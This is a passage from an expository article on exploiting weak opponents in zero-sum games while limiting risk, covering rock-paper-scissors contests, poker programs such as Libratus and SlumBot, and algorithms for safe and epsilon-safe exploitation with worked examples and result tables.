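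Neither Q-learner scored against its challenger. The minimax-Q players won 35.0 and 37.5 per cent of their games, and an equilibrium player would have won half, so they had not finished learning. The percentages also overstate the gap between the minimax-Q players and the Q-learner that trained against Q-learning. That Q-learner lost all 1,200 of its decided games, while the minimax-Q players scored more, conceded more, and finished 1,100 and 1,290 goals behind, which is about the same margin.

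Littman, in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, records two criticisms of the design. Freezing the players before the test prevents them from using the simplest defence, noticing a losing pattern and changing it. A learner may also play very badly in large parts of the game that its training partner avoided. He accepts that separating training from testing is awkward, but still thinks it reasonable to want a finished strategy that is hard to exploit.

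### Rock-paper-scissors contests

In 1999 Darse Billings of the University of Alberta organised a tournament for programs that play rock-paper-scissors, also known as RoShamBo. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (1999), he told entrants that he would not accept a program that chose its moves at random, and that they should not want to enter one because it was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". The field would include weak programs, and a random player cannot profit from them. He distinguished optimal play, which is safe, from maximal play, which takes a risk to exploit an opponent.

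One contestant, Tim Dierks, beat the random player another way. His program, Nostradamus, worked out the state of the computer's random number generator and won every round. Billings kept it out of the official event, but its success shows that the equilibrium guarantee in this game holds only if the opponent cannot predict the random choices.

Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. Bédard-Couture and Kharma (2019) report in *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* that a score within 50 points of zero counted as a tie. Two random players would finish within that margin about 95 per cent of the time. Billings planned two rankings. The first added up each program's points from matches against every other program, so the winner would be the one that won the most points from weak opponents. The second repeatedly removed the lowest finishers until only the strongest were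 left playing each other, so a program could win by beating everyone narrowly.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* later collected 43 programs from these contests, including 25 entries and 18 simple programs that had filled out the field. In matches of 1,000 rounds, the random player averaged 0.2 points, which is zero apart from chance, and 26 of the other programs averaged more. The best, Greenberg, had won the second contest. It averaged 288 points per match and lost only 3.6 points per match to the opponent that did best against it. Compared with Greenberg, the random player gave up about 288 points per match in this field to avoid a loss of about 4.

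The protection was worth more to other programs. Russrocker4, which the games association ICGA lists fourth in the first contest, averaged 172 points per match but lost 530 to one opponent. To account for such losses, the benchmark also ranks programs by average winnings minus the largest average loss to any program in the field. On that measure, the random player rises to 17th and Russrocker4 falls to 29th.

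The average loss of 316 points to the worst opponent still understates the risk, because it counts only opponents from the collection. When the researchers trained eight learning programs against each of the 43 programs and kept the most successful for each, the average rose to 420. Greenberg's 3.6 is also only a lower bound on its exploitability.

A neural network trained against all 43 programs won about 220 points per match against them. When the researchers trained it against 33 and tested it against the other ten, it won 120 to 130 points, a little over half as much but still far more than the random player, which won zero.

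Later contests have had similar results. According to RPS Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a random program ranks near the middle of the site's leaderboard and wins about half its matches, while the top entries win 80 to 90 per cent.

### Mistakes that cost nothing

An opponent who plays rock every time loses nothing on average against the uniform mix in rock-paper-scissors. In most games, though, a safe strategy gains from some of its opponent's mistakes. In poker, for example, folding the best possible hand loses money against any sensible opponent, including one that plays an equilibrium strategy.

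Against the agent's equilibrium strategy, some of the opponent's moves are tied for best and the rest are worse. The opponent loses money when it chooses a worse move, called a *gift*. It loses nothing by choosing among the best moves with the wrong frequencies, although another strategy could exploit this mistake.

Kuhn poker is small enough to check this by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and a player may bet one more chip, which the other must call or fold. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) used an equilibrium strategy that bets with every king and with one jack in three, so a player who holds the queen and faces a bet is up against a king three times in four. Folding loses the chip already in the pot. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise, for an average loss of one chip. The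 equilibrium strategy therefore earns nothing extra from a player who folds every queen or calls with every queen.

An agent that knew its opponent always folded queens would bluff with every jack. Murgoci and colleagues computed what their equilibrium strategy and a best response earn from several simple players:

| Opponent in Kuhn poker | Equilibrium strategy earns (chips per hand) | Best response earns |
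|---|---|---|
| Never bets or calls | 0.144 | 1.000 |
| Calls far too often | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| Bets and calls only with kings | 0 | 0.250 |
| Bluffs every jack and calls with every queen | 0 | 0.250 |

The first two players make outright blunders, such as folding kings or calling with jacks, which can never win. The last two err only in how often they make each play. Even against the first two, the equilibrium strategy wins only part of the money available, because it does nothing to induce more blunders.

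In Leduc hold'em, Murgoci and colleagues' equilibrium strategy earned 0.66 against a player who chose at random, 28 per cent of the 2.38 that a best response would have earned. This is consistent with Milec and colleagues' finding that the best equilibrium strategy earns 32.6 per cent of what a best response earns against such a player. Against a very cautious player, Murgoci and colleagues' strategy earned 0.03 of a possible 0.60.

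### Poker programs and professionals

Because poker offers so many ways to lose money outright, programs that only approximate an equilibrium have done much better there than the random player does in rock-paper-scissors. In 2006, at the first of a series of computer poker competitions, the University of Alberta entered a combination of two versions of Sparbot, its approximate-equilibrium program, and finished ahead of a hobbyist who had built his own approximate-equilibrium program.

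Later competitions in the series used the same two kinds of ranking as Billings. One added up each program's winnings against the whole field. The other repeatedly removed the program with the lowest winnings and recalculated the ranking until one program was left. The two rankings can differ because a program that wins heavily against the weakest entrant loses that advantage once the entrant is removed. In the 2010 two-player no-limit event, Carnegie Mellon University's Tartanian4 came first on total winnings but third by elimination. In 2014 its successor, Tartanian7, won both. Tartanian7 approximated an equilibrium and did not model its opponents, so in that field safe play was good enough to win even the ranking that rewards exploitation.

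Libratus, also from Carnegie Mellon, is the best-known success of this approach. It did not model the four professionals it beat in 2017. Murgoci and colleagues point out that programs of this type treat each hand as independent and discard what earlier hands revealed about the opponent. Libratus used the professionals' play only for overnight calculations of better replies to the bet sizes they had used most. These repaired weaknesses in its own strategy and did not target theirs. Pluribus, its successor for six players, did not adapt to its opponents either.

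The professionals lost to Libratus because nobody can avoid losing moves throughout a game as large as no-limit hold'em. Even tiny Leduc hold'em has 936 distinct decision points. But nobody knows how much more Libratus could have won. Finding out would require the professionals' complete strategies and a best response to them.

An experiment with another program suggests that safe play can give up a large amount. SlumBot, a publicly available poker program, also follows a precomputed approximate equilibrium. Milec and colleagues had access to its strategy and searched for the strongest reply during play, looking a limited number of moves ahead. They won 1.774 ± 0.137 big blinds per hand. *Local best response*, a simpler attack that assumes the betting will stop after the current move, won 1.388. SlumBot would have lost only 0.75 by folding every hand.

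Milec and colleagues observe that even very weak programs, which local best response beats heavily, can tie with equilibrium search or lose to it very slowly. They take this from earlier work rather than their own measurements, but it is what one would expect if these programs are weak mostly because they choose actions with the wrong frequencies. A close result against a strong equilibrium program is therefore poor evidence that a program plays well.

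### Programs that learn to exploit

The obvious way to win more is to watch the opponent and adapt. AlphaExploitem, a neural network that Murgoci and colleagues built, takes as input a record of all earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against strong versions of itself, its own older versions, and hand-written weak players, such as one that calls every bet. The researchers then tested it against those weak players and others that were not in its training.

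| Game and opponents | Equilibrium strategy | AlphaExploitem without its record of earlier hands | AlphaExploitem | Average best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 8 training opponents | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, 12 new opponents | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, 7 training opponents | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, 7 new opponents | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The figures are average winnings per hand. The paper labels some in chips and others in big blinds, but plots them all on a single scale. In Leduc hold'em, equilibrium play won a little over a quarter of what a best response would have won. AlphaExploitem won 72 per cent of the best-response amount against opponents it knew and 60 per cent against new ones. Hiding the record of earlier hands cut its winnings by about half, so much of its profit came from recognising the opponent during play.

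*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) uses a harder test. Its weak Leduc players follow an equilibrium strategy, except that their probabilities are shifted at points where that strategy mixes several moves. A "maniac", for instance, raises too often where the equilibrium sometimes raises. Such mistakes lose nothing against equilibrium play. An equilibrium strategy won between −0.047 and 0.041 big blinds per hand against the twelve players, which is zero within experimental noise, while a best response could have won between 0.15 and 1.26. Safe play therefore gives up all the available winnings against these opponents, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

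StratFormer is also a neural network with a memory of the opponent's behaviour. In training, it first played the equilibrium strategy while learning to predict the opponent's next move. It then learned to move towards a best response, moving further against more exploitable opponents. In 9,000 hands against each of the twelve players, it earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play, a little under a quarter of the available gain.

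Most of StratFormer's average gain came from one opponent. It gained 0.821 per hand against the wildest maniac, and without that player the average falls to 0.041. Against a player who called slightly too often, it did 0.171 per hand worse than equilibrium play. Caen and colleagues suspect that StratFormer bluffed too much against an opponent who rarely folds.

StratFormer also earned 0.050 per hand less than equilibrium play when its opponent was an equilibrium player. If the averages are taken at face value, an agent would do better with StratFormer when about a third or more of its opponents were weak in these ways. If no opponents were as wild as the maniac, more than half would have to be weak.

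This calculation leaves out the opponent a worst-case planner worries about most, one that looks for the program's weaknesses. Both teams checked the safety of their programs by playing them against an equilibrium strategy, and AlphaExploitem finished close to break-even. But a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock also breaks even against an equilibrium opponent, and so does a Kuhn poker player who bluffs every jack. An equilibrium opponent does not look for weaknesses, so the test can miss large ones. The challengers in Littman's experiment were a harder test because they trained specifically to beat a frozen player. The weak players in the 2026 experiments followed rules written in advance, and none of them tried to mislead the program that was learning about them.

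## Can an agent exploit weak opponents and still never lose?

Neither AlphaExploitem nor StratFormer comes with a guarantee against an opponent that studies it. In poker, a program can adapt to exploit its opponent without putting the value of the game at risk, but in rock-paper-scissors it cannot. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm conjectured in 2011 that this was impossible in any game and later disproved it themselves, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. Ganzfried and Sandholm worked out the theory in *Safe opponent exploitation*, a 2012 conference paper, and in a 2015 journal article of the same title.

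### A guarantee for the whole match

Two players play the same zero-sum game *T* times. A strategy for the match is safe in the strict sense if the agent's expected total is at least *T* times the value of the game against any opponent, including one that knows the agent's program, remembers every earlier round and can change its play at any moment. An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy in every round meets this condition.

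Because the condition applies to the total, an agent that has already gained a point on average can use a strategy that might lose a point on average in the next round. The hard part is working out the agent's average gain, which can differ from its actual winnings because of luck.

In *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, Wang, Boularias and colleagues accept a weaker condition than Ganzfried and Sandholm's, which must hold without exception. They estimate a set of strategies that very probably includes the opponent's real one, and their agent's expected payoff is above the game's value with high probability.

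### Gifts

A gift is an opponent's move that loses on average against some equilibrium strategy of the agent. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move breaks even against the agent's only equilibrium strategy, which is to mix the three moves uniformly. Suppose the opponent also has a fourth move that loses one point to everything. The value of the game is still 0, since a sensible opponent never uses the new move, but the agent's uniform mix now gains a point whenever the opponent uses it.

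A move that is a gift against the agent's best mix can still be the best reply to another strategy. In the Top and Bottom game, the agent's best mix played Top with probability 3/7 and guaranteed an average of 1/7. Suppose the column player also has a third move that gives the agent −2 against Top and 3 against Bottom. This move is the column player's best reply to an agent that always plays Top. Against the agent's best mix, it gives the agent 6/7 on average, which is 5/7 more than the value of the game.

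Ganzfried and Sandholm proved that an agent can depart from equilibrium play and stay safe exactly when the opponent has a gift to give. (The result leaves aside trivial games in which all the agent's strategies are equally safe.)

To see why gifts are necessary, suppose a game has none and the agent's program uses a strategy that is not maximin after some sequence of earlier rounds. An opponent who knows the program can play the moves that lead there without losing anything, because until then the agent plays equilibrium strategies, and every reply to them earns the agent exactly the game's value. If the match reaches that point, the opponent plays its best response and the agent averages less than the value. In all other rounds the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, which holds the agent to at most the value. The agent's expected total is therefore less than *T* times the value.

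Gifts are also sufficient, because an agent that has received one can stake it. It needs a rule for how much it may stake.

### Why lucky wins are not enough

Risking only what the agent is ahead by is not a safe strategy, even in a two-round match of rock-paper-scissors.

The agent plays the uniform mix in the first round, so it wins, draws or loses with probability 1/3 each. If it wins a point, it risks that point in the second round by playing a pure move, say paper because the opponent has just played rock. An opponent who knows the rule plays scissors and wins the point back. If the agent draws or loses the first round, it plays the uniform mix again and averages 0 in the second. Its average total is therefore 0 after a first-round win or draw and −1 after a loss, which gives an expected total of −1/3.

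The agent gambles away its lucky wins without recovering its unlucky losses, so its average loss grows with the length of the match. Over 100 rounds against the same opponent, an agent that follows this rule finishes almost six points behind on average, although it gambles only when it is ahead.

### Risking what the agent has won in expectation

Ganzfried and Sandholm's main algorithm, Risk What You've Won in Expectation, takes luck out of the account. The agent keeps a running credit *k*, which starts at 0, and goes through the same steps in every round *t*:

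1. It finds all the strategies whose exploitability is at most *k*ₜ, and picks the one that earns the most against its opponent model.
2. It draws a move at random from that strategy and plays it.
3. It sees the opponent's move *b*ₜ and updates the model.
4. It updates the credit: *k*ₜ₊₁ = *k*ₜ + *u*(*s*ₜ, *b*ₜ) − *v*

Here *s*ₜ is the mixed strategy the agent used and *v* is the value of the game. The formula uses the average payoff of the mix against the opponent's move, regardless of which move the agent drew. If the agent plays the uniform mix and beats rock with paper, its credit does not change, because the mix averages 0 against rock.

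The proof that this is safe has two steps. First, the credit never falls below zero. In each round the agent's strategy has exploitability of at most *k*ₜ, so its average payoff is at least *v* − *k*ₜ, and the update lowers the credit by at most *k*ₜ. Second, summing the updates over the match shows that the final credit equals the sum of the average payoffs minus *T* × *v*. Since the final credit is at least zero, the sum is at least *T* × *v*. The agent's actual winnings differ from that sum only through the randomness of its own draws, which averages to zero.

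An agent plays six rounds of rock-paper-scissors with the losing fourth move. It believes from earlier matches that its opponent usually plays rock.

| Round | Credit before | Agent's strategy | Opponent's move | Average payoff | Credit after | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Uniform mix (draws paper) | Rock | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | Uniform mix | Fourth move | +1 | 1 | +1 |
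| 3 | 1 | Always paper | Rock | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| 4 | 2 | Always paper | Scissors | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | Always paper | Scissors | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | Uniform mix (draws rock) | Rock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lucky win in round 1 adds no credit, so the agent keeps playing safely. The gift in round 2 adds credit, which the agent uses to play for rock. The right guess in round 3 raises the credit further. The opponent then adapts and takes everything back, but it cannot take more because the agent returns to the uniform mix as soon as the credit runs out.

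An agent that played the uniform mix throughout would have averaged one point from this match, but the exploiting agent averaged none. So the algorithm can earn less than equilibrium play would have against the same opponent moves. It protects the value of the game but risks losing the gifts. An opponent can use a gift as bait, but on average it gives up at least as much as it can win by doing so.

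Smaller gifts allow smaller departures. If the fourth move lost only a quarter of a point, one gift would let the agent play paper with probability 7/12, rock with probability 4/12 and scissors with probability 1/12. That mix gains half a point on average against rock and loses a quarter against paper or scissors. If the opponent then played rock, the agent's credit would rise from 1/4 to 3/4.

Two other algorithms from the same paper use the same account, but they either exploit fully or play an equilibrium strategy. Best Equilibrium and Full Exploitation When Possible plays a full best response to the model whenever the credit covers that response's exploitability. Otherwise it plays the equilibrium strategy that does best against the model. With quarter-point gifts in this game, it would need four before it could switch to paper. Best Equilibrium Followed by Full Exploitation waits until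 the credit covers a best response in every remaining round. In the six-round match, it would keep its one point of credit through rounds 3, 4 and 5, when it would need 4, 3 and 2 points, and play paper only in round 6.

McCracken and Bowling had used a similar account in 2004. Their method, Safe Policy Selection, adds a small allowance to the credit each round, such as β/*t* in round *t*, which lets the agent gamble even in games without gifts. The average allowance per round approaches zero, so the agent is safe in an endless match, but it can fall short in a finite one. With β = 1, the allowances total about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds. Jeary and Turrini regard the possible shortfall as the method's main theoretical drawback, since real matches are finite.

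### Keeping the account when cards are hidden

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's move gives the agent everything it needs for the update. In poker, the agent sees only what the opponent did with one hand, not what it would have done with others. The algorithm therefore assumes that the opponent is using the strategy that would hurt the agent most among those consistent with what it just did, and credits the agent with its average payoff against that strategy.

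Kuhn poker shows how cautious this is. Suppose the agent moves first, bets with every king and one jack in three, and checks with every queen. If the opponent calls a bet with a jack, the agent must have a king, so the call loses two chips where a fold would have lost one. The agent credits itself with only 1/6 of a chip for this mistake. The opponent holds a jack and faces a bet in one hand in six, so a strategy with this single flaw loses an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand.

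If the opponent always makes this mistake, the agent gains 1/6 of a chip per hand, but it adds credit only when it sees the mistake, which happens in one hand in six. After 36 hands, it has gained six chips on average but may risk only one.

Folding a king to the same bet also costs the opponent 1/6 of a chip per hand, but the agent can count that loss only if it sees the card. Poker players don't usually show the cards they fold, and an agent that sees only a fold has to allow for the possibility that the opponent held a jack, for which folding is correct.

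### Results in Kuhn poker

Jeary and Turrini tested versions of all three algorithms in two enlarged forms of Kuhn poker, one with six cards instead of three and one with four bet sizes instead of one. Their versions measure the credit from the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy, or baseline, rather than from the exact value of the game as the originals do. These two values are almost the same when the baseline is very close to an equilibrium strategy.

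The agent always moved first, which is a disadvantage because the second player sees what the first has done. Each match lasted 1,000 hands, and the researchers played 40,000 matches for each combination of agent and opponent. Both players showed their cards at the end of each hand. The agent faced four opponents:

- The random player chose among its legal actions with equal probability.
- The sophisticated player stayed within 0.2 of a near-equilibrium strategy's probabilities at every decision.
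- The dynamic player chose at random for 100 hands and then played a best response for 900.
- The equilibrium player followed a near-equilibrium strategy throughout.

The next table gives the average winnings per hand, in chips, with six cards and a near-equilibrium baseline whose worst case was −0.0611.

| Agent | Random | Sophisticated | Dynamic | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 0.1407 | −0.0376 | −0.0412 | −0.0611 |
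| Waits, then exploits to the end | 0.1717 | −0.0370 | −0.0420 | −0.0611 |
| Full best response when affordable | 0.2017 | −0.0366 | −0.0397 | −0.0611 |
| Risks what it has won in expectation | 0.2701 | −0.0360 | −0.0352 | −0.0609 |

The last algorithm nearly doubled the winnings against the random player without measurably worsening the results against the equilibrium player. In the game with four bet sizes, it raised the winnings against the random player from 0.2389 to 0.5826.

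With six cards, the algorithm gained only 0.0016 per hand against the sophisticated player, or 1.6 chips over a whole match. A player this close to equilibrium gives few gifts, and it mostly errs by making reasonable plays too often or too rarely. For the same reason, the algorithm would have earned no credit from StratFormer's twelve test opponents if it had started from the equilibrium strategy they were built around. With four bet sizes, the algorithm gained more against the sophisticated player, and its loss fell from 0.0269 per hand to 0.0097.

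The dynamic player is the harder test because it gives away chips and then tries to win them back. Only the algorithm that waits did worse against it than the baseline, in both games. With four bet sizes, it lost 0.0287 per hand, compared with 0.0176 for the baseline. It probably built up credit while the opponent played randomly, then risked that credit on a best response to random play after the opponent had changed strategy. It still stayed above its guaranteed minimum, as the theory requires.

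Jeary and Turrini suggest that the all-or-nothing algorithm may still be the practical choice. Finding the best strategy within a given exploitability limit takes much more computation than finding a plain best response, and the agent needs a new strategy every round.

### What if the starting strategy can itself lose?

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need at least one exact equilibrium strategy to fall back on when the credit is zero. Programs for no-limit hold'em have only an exploitable blueprint, so they have no strategy that meets the condition when the credit is zero.

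Jeary and Turrini keep the algorithms and lower the floor. They replace the value *v* with *v*′, the payoff of the baseline against the opponent that hurts it most:

*k*ₜ₊₁ = *k*ₜ + *u*(*s*ₜ, *b*ₜ) − *v*′

The hidden-card version changes in the same way. The proof carries over, and the agent's expected total is now at least *T* × *v*′. This property, called *prime-safety*, means that exploiting the opponent never makes the agent's worst case worse than the baseline's.

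The floor is lower, so the agent also earns credit more easily. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player's baseline is rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with 0.3 each. An opponent who always plays paper wins an average of 0.1 per round against it, so *v*′ is −0.1. Against an opponent who plays rock, the baseline averages 0, which is 0.1 above *v*′, so the agent adds 0.1 to its credit each round. After ten such rounds it can risk a full point by playing paper, even though rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. The agent earns this credit because the opponent has not yet exploited the weakness in the agent's baseline.

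The experiments show the same effect. The researchers computed weaker baselines for the six-card game by solving versions with only three, four or five cards and crudely translating the results to six. The exploiting agent in this table is the one that risks what it has won in expectation.

| Cards in the solved version | Baseline's worst case | Baseline against random | Exploiting agent against random | Baseline against dynamic | Exploiting agent against dynamic |
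|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.0611 | 0.1407 | 0.2701 | −0.0412 | −0.0352 |
| 5 | −0.0721 | 0.0501 | 0.3710 | −0.0596 | −0.0347 |
| 4 | −0.0750 | 0.0791 | 0.4004 | −0.0597 | −0.0339 |
| 3 | −0.0978 | 0.0356 | 0.4813 | −0.0845 | −0.0472 |

Against the random player, the three-card baseline won the least when the agent stuck to it and the most when the agent used it as a starting point for exploitation. Its lower worst-case guarantee let the agent play more aggressively, which wins more against a random player. The four-card baseline also won more against the random player than the five-card one, although its worst case was slightly worse.

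An agent that starts from a weak baseline can lose heavily to an opponent who exploits it. In the game with four bet sizes, a baseline computed with only one bet size had a worst case of −0.2972 per hand, compared with −0.0556 for the near-equilibrium baseline. The dynamic player won 0.2232 per hand from the weak baseline and 0.1547 from the agent that used that baseline as its starting point for exploitation. It won only 0.0176 from the near-equilibrium baseline, which did not try to exploit it. Over a match, the near-equilibrium baseline lost about 137 fewer chips than the best exploiting algorithm starting from the weak baseline.

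Researchers working on larger games have adopted similar floors. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a condition called adaptation safety, which requires that the agent be no more exploitable than if it had not tried to exploit anyone. The paper argues that the traditional condition is too strict for games in which even the cautious strategy has weaknesses. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) sets the floor at the worst-case value of a precomputed blueprint strategy, minus an allowance that the user chooses. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) compute the worst case of each complete strategy before the agent plays it and compare it with an approximate reference value.

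These guarantees depend on how good the baseline strategy is and how accurately its worst case is calculated. Jeary and Turrini expect that a computer can find a baseline's worst case even in two-player no-limit hold'em, but so far the figures for programs that play games of that size are only lower bounds on their worst-case losses. An agent that used SlumBot as its baseline could satisfy prime-safety and still lose as much as Milec and colleagues won from SlumBot, which is more than twice what it would lose by folding every hand.

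## How much profit does a limited risk buy?

Strict safe exploitation earns nothing from opponents who give no gifts, such as StratFormer's twelve test opponents. An agent can profit from such opponents only if it accepts some risk of losing.

McCracken and Bowling put a limit on the loss. A strategy is *epsilon-safe* if its expected payoff can fall below the value of the game by at most a chosen amount ε, whatever the opponent does:

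*u*(*s*, *t*) ≥ *v* − ε for every strategy *t* of the opponent

If ε is 0, only maximin strategies qualify, and a larger ε admits more strategies. The agent picks the qualifying strategy that earns the most according to its opponent model. If the model is wrong, the agent loses at most ε per round on average.

### Small risks are the best value

Suppose the agent may risk 0.1 points per round against the rock-biased player, who plays rock half the time. Its best plan is to play the uniform mix with 0.1 of probability moved from scissors to paper. This earns 0.05 points per round from that player, but an ideal opponent could win 0.1 points per round by playing paper or scissors.

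A simpler plan is to play paper with probability 0.1 and the uniform mix otherwise. This also risks 0.1 but earns only 0.025.

| Most the agent may lose per round | Best strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | It earns from the rock-biased player | A mix of uniform play and always paper earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.33, 0.43, 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
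| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The simple mix loses 0.1 to an opponent who plays scissors but breaks even against one who plays paper, so it leaves part of its risk allowance unused. The better strategy doesn't reduce how often it plays rock, which protects it against scissors, and it loses 0.1 to either move. Up to a risk of 1/3, each point of risk adds half a point of profit. At that point the agent has stopped playing scissors and can play paper more often only by playing rock less often, so each further point of risk adds an eighth of a point.

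This kind of improvement is impossible in some games. In matching pennies, each player has only two moves, so every strategy that leans towards the best response is a mix of equilibrium play and the best response. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that mixing gives the best possible trade-off there. If the agent puts weight λ on the best response, it falls 1 − λ short of the ideal payoff when its belief about the opponent is right and up to 1 + λ short when the belief is wrong.

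McCracken and Bowling tested their method on the 24 programs that tried to predict their opponents in the 1999 rock-paper-scissors contest. Each program recommended a move, and the agent played that move with the highest probability its current risk limit allowed. The limit rose and fell with the running account described in the last section. Over 50 tournaments, 15 of the 24 programs scored significantly more with the limit than without it, and none scored significantly less. The limit cut Russrocker4's heavy losses to the two strongest programs to 14 and 6 points per match, and it still won as much from the weakest ones. The strongest program, Iocaine Powder, had little to gain from protection, and its total went from 4,123 to 4,116.

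They then repeated the experiment with Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that shifts weight between following the program and playing at random, so it can play only simple mixes of the two. Hedge helped 12 programs but significantly hurt five of the stronger ones, including Iocaine Powder, which fell to 3,932. Hedge also had to learn the right weight during the match, so its restriction to simple mixes may not explain the whole difference.

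### The restricted Nash response

In rock-paper-scissors, a small linear program is enough to find the best epsilon-safe strategy, but in poker this calculation is far too large. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) shows how to compute such strategies with an ordinary equilibrium solver.

A *restricted Nash response* is the agent's equilibrium strategy in a modified game that starts with a coin toss. With probability *p*, the opponent has to follow the agent's model of it for the whole hand. Otherwise, it can play however it likes. The agent never sees the result of the toss. With *p* = 0, the response is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with *p* = 1, it is a best response to the model.

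The probability *p* that the opponent follows the model determines how much risk is worth taking. Against the rock-biased player, each point risked at first gains half a point if the opponent follows the model and loses a full point if the opponent is free to play anything. That risk is worth taking when *p*/2 is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 2/3. Beyond that first stretch, each further point risked gains only an eighth of a point, so the extra risk is worth taking only when *p* is above 8/9. The solver returns the uniform mix when *p* is below 2/3, one third rock and two thirds paper when *p* is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper when *p* is above 8/9.

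Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response *s* with exploitability ε wins at least as much against the opponent model *m* as any other strategy with exploitability of at most ε.

1. The free opponent does its worst against *s*, so it holds the agent to *v* − ε. The agent's payoff in the modified game is therefore *p* *u*(*s*, *m*) + (1 − *p*)(*v* − ε).
2. Take any other strategy *s*′ whose exploitability is at most ε. It earns at least *v* − ε against the same free opponent, so its payoff in the modified game is at least *p* *u*(*s*′, *m*) + (1 − *p*)(*v* − ε).
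3. Since *s* is a best response in the modified game, it earns at least as much there as *s*′. Removing the common term and dividing by *p* gives *u*(*s*, *m*) ≥ *u*(*s*′, *m*).

For the same risk, a restricted response earns at least as much as a mix of equilibrium play and a full best response, and usually much more. A mix that gives the best response a weight of 6 per cent gets 6 per cent of the profit for about 6 per cent of the risk. In Leduc hold'em, Li and Huang computed a restricted response to a player who called far too often, and it earned 46 per cent of the best response's gain with 6 per cent of its exploitability.

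The best response does badly in a mix because it ignores risk. When one move is even slightly better than another, it always plays that move. Against an opponent close to equilibrium, it makes many of these extreme choices and gains very little money from them. Among the strategies Li and Huang charted, the best response to the mildest opponent was the most exploitable, and an ideal opponent could win 3.01 chips per hand from it.

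### Results in limit hold'em

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. They modeled seven poker programs, most of them from about five million observed hands each, and computed an approximate best response and a restricted Nash response to each program. They set *p* so that the restricted Nash response's exploitability, measured in a simplified version of the game, was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with 750 for folding every hand.

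| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program wins | Restricted Nash response wins | Approximate best response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 |
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 |
| S1239 | 70 | 111 | 106 |
| S2298 | 17 | 31 | 33 |

Against the five stronger programs, the restricted response won most of what the best response won. Against A60 and A80, two failed experiments that play very badly, it won about a quarter as much as the best response, but still six or seven times as much as the near-equilibrium program.

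The best responses did much worse against programs other than their targets. The one built for A60 lost between 305 and 701 to each of the others, while the restricted response built for A60 lost at most 45. S1239 and S1399 come from the same method and differ only in how long the computer ran, but the best response to S1399 won only 75 from S1239, while S1239's own best response won 106. The restricted responses won 105 and 111, so they were exploiting weaknesses that the two programs share.

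Averaged over the whole field, the restricted responses won between 43 and 78 per hand, and the near-equilibrium program won 56. A restricted response is therefore worth using mainly when the agent has some idea whom it is facing. The researchers also built a player that chose among four counter-strategies during a match according to how well each was doing. Against two programs it had no model of, this player won more than the near-equilibrium program when the four were restricted responses, but did poorly when they were best responses.

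### Models built from little data

The proof assumes that the model is accurate when the opponent follows it. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) shows what happens when the model comes from too few observations. The test opponent, similar to a program called Orange, was slightly too aggressive because its designers had computed it for a version of poker that pays the winner 7 per cent extra. A counter-strategy could win at most 28 thousandths of a bet per game from it.

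They modeled Orange by counting how often it made each move in each situation, and assumed that it would always call in situations they had never seen. As they raised *p*, the restricted responses won more from the model, but beyond a certain point they won less from Orange itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising *p* made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable. The method worked with data from Orange's games against Probe, a simple program that never folds and so draws its opponent into many different situations, but a million games of Orange against itself were useless.

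Their remedy, the *data-biased response*, gives each situation its own *p*. If the agent has never seen the opponent in a situation, *p* is zero and the solver assumes the worst. In one version, *p* rises with each observation and reaches its maximum after ten. This version did not overfit even when the maximum was 1. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, it won very little extra but added little risk unless the maximum was 1. It could also learn something from Orange's games against itself. A version that set *p* to 1 after a single observation still overfitted.

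### Adapting in the middle of a hand

A restricted Nash response covers the whole game, so the agent has to solve everything again whenever its model changes. Liu and colleagues avoid this by solving only the current subgame. Their method, *Safe Exploitation Search*, builds on Maxmargin and chooses the strategy that maximises

α Σₕ *p̂*(*h*) *d*(*h*) + (1 − α) minₕ *d*(*h*)

Here *d*(*h*) is how much less the opponent can win with hand *h* than it would under the blueprint, and *p̂*(*h*) is the agent's estimate of how likely that hand is. With α = 0 the method is Maxmargin. A larger α makes the agent defend more against the hands the opponent probably holds.

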